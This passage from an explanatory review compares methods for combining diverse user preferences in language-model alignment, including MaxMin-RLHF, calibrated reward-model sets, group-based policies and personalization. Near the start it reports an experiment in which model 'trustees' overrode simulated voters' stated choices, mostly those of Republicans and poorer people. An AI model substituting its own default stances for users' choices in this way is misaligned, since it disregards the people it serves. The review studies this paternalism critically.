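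When most of the weight was on the long term, trustees moved toward the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested policies, trustees moved toward the same model's default, meaning the stance it took when it voted without a biography. This default was usually the liberal stance. The table gives the share of votes that matched it.

| Imaginary voters | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
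|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Fulay and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between better-informed decisions and bias. Drift toward the models' default stances could also explain the results. On all five subjects with an expert consensus, the default matched the experts' stance, so drift would produce both findings without any reasoning about the voter's interests. A fairer test would include subjects on which a model's default contradicts the experts.

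The experiment did not measure anyone's welfare, because the voters and their interests were fictional. Its most useful evidence is about paternalism. The trustees changed the votes of Republicans and poorer people far more than those of Democrats and richer people, and the gap between delegate and trustee was generally larger in the two bigger models. If a company used such a trustee to correct for ignorance or adapted preferences, the trustee would most often override people whose answers already differed from the model's. Fulay and colleagues suggest repeating the work with real people and asking whether they endorse the trustee's reasoning once they understand the trade-off. Their endorsement would be some evidence that the model had found what Harsanyi called their true preferences.

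## Alternatives to one average score

A designer may be unable to measure average utility, or may reject it as a goal because it lets large gains for some people outweigh hardship for others. The designer can combine utilities into one score in other ways, but most require more information than an average does. The designer can also give different users different responses, which avoids some comparisons between people but requires knowing something about each user.

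### Why choice data favour weighted sums

Suppose a developer knows how each type of user chooses between responses, and all types follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same known choice precision. The choices then determine the differences between each type's utilities for the responses. But adding a constant to all of one type's utilities changes no choice probability, so the choices don't determine the utility levels. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only affine combinations of the types' utilities (weighted sums plus a constant) rank the responses in the same order for every set of utilities that fits the data.

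An example with two types shows why. Suppose moving from one response to another lowers the first type's utility by 1 unit and raises the second's by 4. Since the utility levels are unknown, the designer can judge this change only by those two numbers. If the designer considers the change neutral, then doubling, halving or reversing it must also be neutral. A gain of 4 units to the second type therefore always offsets a loss of 1 to the first, as in a weighted sum with a weight of 4 on the first type and 1 on the second.

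Nash welfare, the product of the types' utilities, fails this test. It ranks utilities of 2 and 2 above 3 and 1, but adding 10 to all of the second type's utilities reverses the order, because the products change from 4 and 3 to 24 and 33. Maximin, often called max-min in work on language models, fails for the same reason. Borda count passes the test, but the theorem doesn't cover it because a response's score depends partly on the utilities of the other responses.

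The theorem does not specify the weights. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights for all users, but accept that a policymaker might count disadvantaged people more heavily. In the college-aid example, suppose each low-income student counts w times as much as a high-income student. Showing the grant information is then better if 0.2 × 10w exceeds 0.8, that is, if w exceeds 0.4. If low-income students gain only 1 unit, w must exceed 4. A developer can therefore use extra weight to protect a group without knowing utility levels, but still has to know who belongs to the group and how large its utility gaps are.

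### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min requires identifying who is worst off, so utility levels must be comparable across people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless applies it to language models. The method requires data that record which annotator made each comparison, and the number of groups must be fixed in advance. It fits one reward model per group by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting each model to its assigned annotators, and repeating until the assignments settle. Then, at each step of policy training, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score and adjusts the policy to raise that score.

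They defend this objective on moral grounds, appealing to the egalitarian principle that society should maximise the utility of its worst-off members and arguing that a single reward model neglects minorities. These arguments give a reason to want utility levels that can be compared between people, but they don't provide a way to obtain them.

In the college-aid example, a policy that shows the grant information with probability q gives high-income students an average utility of −q and low-income students 10q. Max-min sets q to 0. In the earlier variant, low-income students are ten units worse off under both options. They make the same choices, but their average becomes 10q − 10, and max-min sets q to 10/11. Max-min is easier to defend when outside evidence, such as family income, shows who is worst off, or when the designer thinks that neglecting a group in need is a worse mistake than misjudging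 its level of utility.

A developer could instead set each group's zero at the original model's average score for that group, and compare gains rather than levels. This in effect gives every group a veto. If the original model showed the grant information half the time, showing it more often would hurt high-income students and showing it less often would hurt low-income students, so max-min would change nothing. Brodkey and colleagues describe a compromise by Latham and Moharrami (2026), who maximise average utility subject to a minimum for each protected group. Those minimums also depend on levels.

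Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, an ordinary reward model correctly predicted the minority's choices 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 70% when the groups were equal in size. By the minority's standard, the max-min policy's responses beat the original model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for ordinary RLHF on the ten-to-one data.

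That comparison favors the method, because the researchers fitted its reward models to equal amounts of data from each group. Against ordinary RLHF on similarly balanced data, its lead ranged from 0.8 to 8 percentage points across three pairs of groups. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so the evidence for an advantage is weak. *MPO* (2025) also notes that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

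Clustering reveals lasting differences between groups of annotators but hides differences within each group. Because each annotator belongs to a single group, it also hides changes in what one person wants from one situation to the next. If there are too few groups, a small group with an unusual need gets merged into a larger one, and if there are too many, a handful of annotators can determine the objective, because max-min ignores group size.

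### Sets of reward models that match the votes

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid both annotator labels and a single score. They train a set of k reward models with weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1, and let the models vote on each pair of responses:

p̂(a, b) = Σ_j α_j × [1 if model j scores a above b, otherwise 0].

The set is pairwise calibrated if p̂(a, b) equals the human win rate p(a, b) for every pair. The error ε is the average of (p̂ − p)² over pairs. In the college-aid example, two models with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are perfectly calibrated if the first ranks omitting the grant information above showing it and the second ranks showing it above omitting it.

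A fairly small set of reward models is enough for approximate calibration. Suppose a share p of all annotators prefer a to b. In a random sample of k annotators, the share who prefer a has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, at most 1/(4k). Some set of k reward models must do at least as well as the average random sample, so 25 models can keep the typical error within 10 percentage points. But unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for one prompt with every win rate known.

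Halpern and colleagues train the models one at a time. They fit each new model mainly to the pairs where the existing set's predictions are furthest from the vote split, then readjust the weights. This requires several judgements on each pair, and the developer must keep the split, not only the majority's choice. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower error than the best possible single model that treats every pair as unanimous. This is a weak comparison, because such a model has an error of at least 0.16 on a 60 to 40 split, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that predicts 60% has none.

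A set is useful because each member represents a consistent point of view, so a developer can train a separate policy from each. The paper describes three ways to use these policies. A system can show the user all of their answers or combine the answers into one. It can instead pick the policy that best fits a preference the user has declared, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. For the college-aid company, drawing at random would do no better than a random dictatorship, but offering both answers would let each student read the one that is useful to them.

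The set shows that people disagree, but not who holds each view or how much they care. The views in it may also be wrong. As the comparison of Borda count with plurality showed, the rankings b-a-c and c-a-b produce the same pairwise ties as a-b-c and c-b-a, so a set built from either pair is perfectly calibrated for both populations. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that only richer data, such as rankings or best-of-several choices, could tell the two populations apart.

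They also prove that a developer can remove extreme models from a set without losing much calibration. They measure how extreme a model is by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, so a model that reflects a minority's real need can look extreme. In the college-aid example, the model that favours the grant information, which low-income students need, disagrees with 80% of users, and the other model disagrees with 20%. A limit of twice the lowest rate of disagreement, or 40%, would remove the model that favours the grant information.

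### Policies that depend on group membership

If different users can receive different responses, a developer who knows which groups each user belongs to can avoid many trade-offs between groups. But groups overlap, so six of them can divide users into as many as 64 combinations, which would leave little data for learning a separate policy for each.

Brodkey and colleagues designed groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) for this problem. For each group, it keeps a lottery over responses and a weight. Someone who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' lotteries, and a single comparison from that person updates all of them. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group with 1% of the users requires about ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10%.

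With enough data, no fixed lottery beats the policy by a meaningful margin within any group. Each group therefore gets the same guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The guarantee improves when group members agree, and distortion approaches 1 if they all have the same favourite response and the policy is allowed to produce it.

The coffee study used ratings by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age, coffee expertise and working from home. The researchers also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table gives the average distortion in the group that fared worst.

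| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The same algorithm did much worse without information about the groups. But for the coffees, serving one at random was almost as good for the worst-off group. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgement, after they had already seen the data. These results are for choices without error, but the advantage over NLHF persisted when the researchers added Bradley–Terry noise.

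Group membership doesn't reveal differences among a group's members. Suppose 60% of low-income students already receive the grant and lose 1 unit from reading about it, while the other 40% gain 26.5 units. The group still gains 10 units on average, but if students choose without error, most of them vote against the information, so a group policy learned from their comparisons would leave it out. Recording who already has the grant would solve this problem, though members of the new groups may differ in other ways.

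### Inferring preferences from a few answers

A system can also infer what a user wants without assigning the user to a known group. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reward model that summarises a user's past comparisons in a short list of numbers and uses that list to score new responses. Sun, Xu and Wei aim to infer the preferences of people unlike anyone in the training data in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026). Their transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, uses a few of a person's comparisons to predict the next one without retraining.

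They prove that this can fail even with unlimited comparisons. In their model, a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The network averages the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses, then applies a fixed linear formula to estimate the weights. But choice probabilities level off as preferences grow stronger, so the formula underestimates strong preferences relative to weak ones.

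Suppose someone gives warmth a weight of 4 and detail a weight of 1. Half of their comparisons differ by one unit of warmth and half by one unit of detail. On the network's scale, the averages are 0.48 for warmth and 0.23 for detail, so a formula that treats the features alike makes warmth only 2.1 times as important as detail, instead of 4 times. This person prefers a response with one more unit of warmth and three fewer of detail, but the formula would reject it.

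The failure comes from the network, not from the comparisons. If the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model of known precision, an ordinary statistical fit to enough of the same person's answers would recover the weights of 4 and 1. The proof covers a single-layer network with a simplified, linear form of attention.

Sun and colleagues instead add response times and report much better predictions for unfamiliar people on both synthetic data and records of human decisions. In the drift-diffusion model, the utility gap is exactly proportional to the average choice, coded as +1 or −1, divided by the average response time. Response times can therefore help a linear formula, although the earlier doubts about reading speed and caution still apply.

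Inference from a user's own answers can reveal lasting tastes that no group label captures, but it reveals less about the user's present situation. Someone whose July answers favoured the beach may want a museum in January, and comparisons of tone or length reveal little about whether a student can pay for college. Sun and colleagues recognise that a person's preferences change with experience and context. A system that uses recent answers can follow such changes only if those answers reflect them.

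### How people think rankings should be combined

When one response must serve everyone, a designer might ask which rule people consider fair. In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) had 405 students in Zurich make choices for groups of five online workers. The workers had ranked tasks such as labelling images and filtering hate speech. Each student saw how the workers ranked three ways of dividing the tasks, but the options were shown as abstract symbols so that students could not impose their own views of the work. Some of the students' decisions determined what real workers did.

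For each student, the researchers found the rule that best explained the student's choices in 17 such problems. More than 60% of the students chose as if second place earned more than the ½ point it gets under Borda count. Fewer than 5% followed majority rule between pairs of options, and about 1% followed plurality. The rules fit the choices well, and 42% of students followed their assigned rule in all 17 problems.

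Two of the problems show how far this preference for compromise went.

| Workers' rankings | Chose b, everyone's second choice | Chose c, the majority's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank c-b-a, two rank a-b-c | 61% | 38% |
| Four rank c-b-a, one ranks a-b-c | 29% | 70% |

Most students overrode a narrow majority to spare two workers their last choice, but did not override a majority of four to one. Ambuehl and Bernheim found similar attitudes in general samples from the United States and Sweden, using decisions about donations to charity. A revised version of the paper, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (2021, revised 2024), adds that hard-to-manipulate rules tend to produce results people find unappealing.

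The students also seem to have used ranks to guess how strongly workers felt. Their choices remained consistent when the researchers removed an option a student had not chosen but still showed its place in the rankings, but often changed when the option was removed from the rankings too. This suggests that people would use direct information about intensity if they had it, although the students also gave some weight to the ranks themselves.

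Such attitudes cannot show which rule is best for welfare, and decisions about small paid tasks may not carry over to college or medicine. But the attitudes matter to a developer who wants a rule that users will accept. They also weaken the complaint that Borda count favours compromise, since most people in the experiment wanted more compromise than it provides. To follow them, a developer would have to keep whole rankings instead of pooled comparisons.

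### Objections to personalization

Personalization depends on recognising users correctly. Suppose the college-aid company guesses each student's income from the conversation, is right 70% of the time for both groups, and shows the grant information only to students it believes are poor. Average utility is then 0.2 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.3 × 1 = 1.16, slightly less than the 1.2 from showing it to everyone. At 90% accuracy it would be 1.72, but the poor students it misidentified would still not see the information they most need, and the company would be acting on a guess about something private.

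Group labels are also only a rough guide to what people want. Halpern and colleagues point out that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that language models told to adopt a group's perspective often produce stereotypes. A policy fitted closely to each user may also create echo chambers and deepen polarisation, which is one reason they keep their sets of reward models small. On highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than mirroring anyone's view, though they warn that neutral wording can also be biased.

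A personalized system can also repeat a user's mistakes. For example, if a student skips the grant information only because the grant is unfamiliar, the system might leave it out. Asking about the student's goals would be more useful than inferring a lack of interest.

Many decisions have to be the same for everyone. A town that can afford only one new building cannot give each resident a different one. An AI developer has to decide for all users whether to provide instructions for making a weapon, because many of the people at risk are not part of the conversation. Shirali and colleagues add cases where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, such as when a user would rather hear that a false claim is true. Someone has to choose how to weigh people's interests against each other in these decisions, and Shirali and colleagues regard that choice as more of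 a social and policy question than a technical one.
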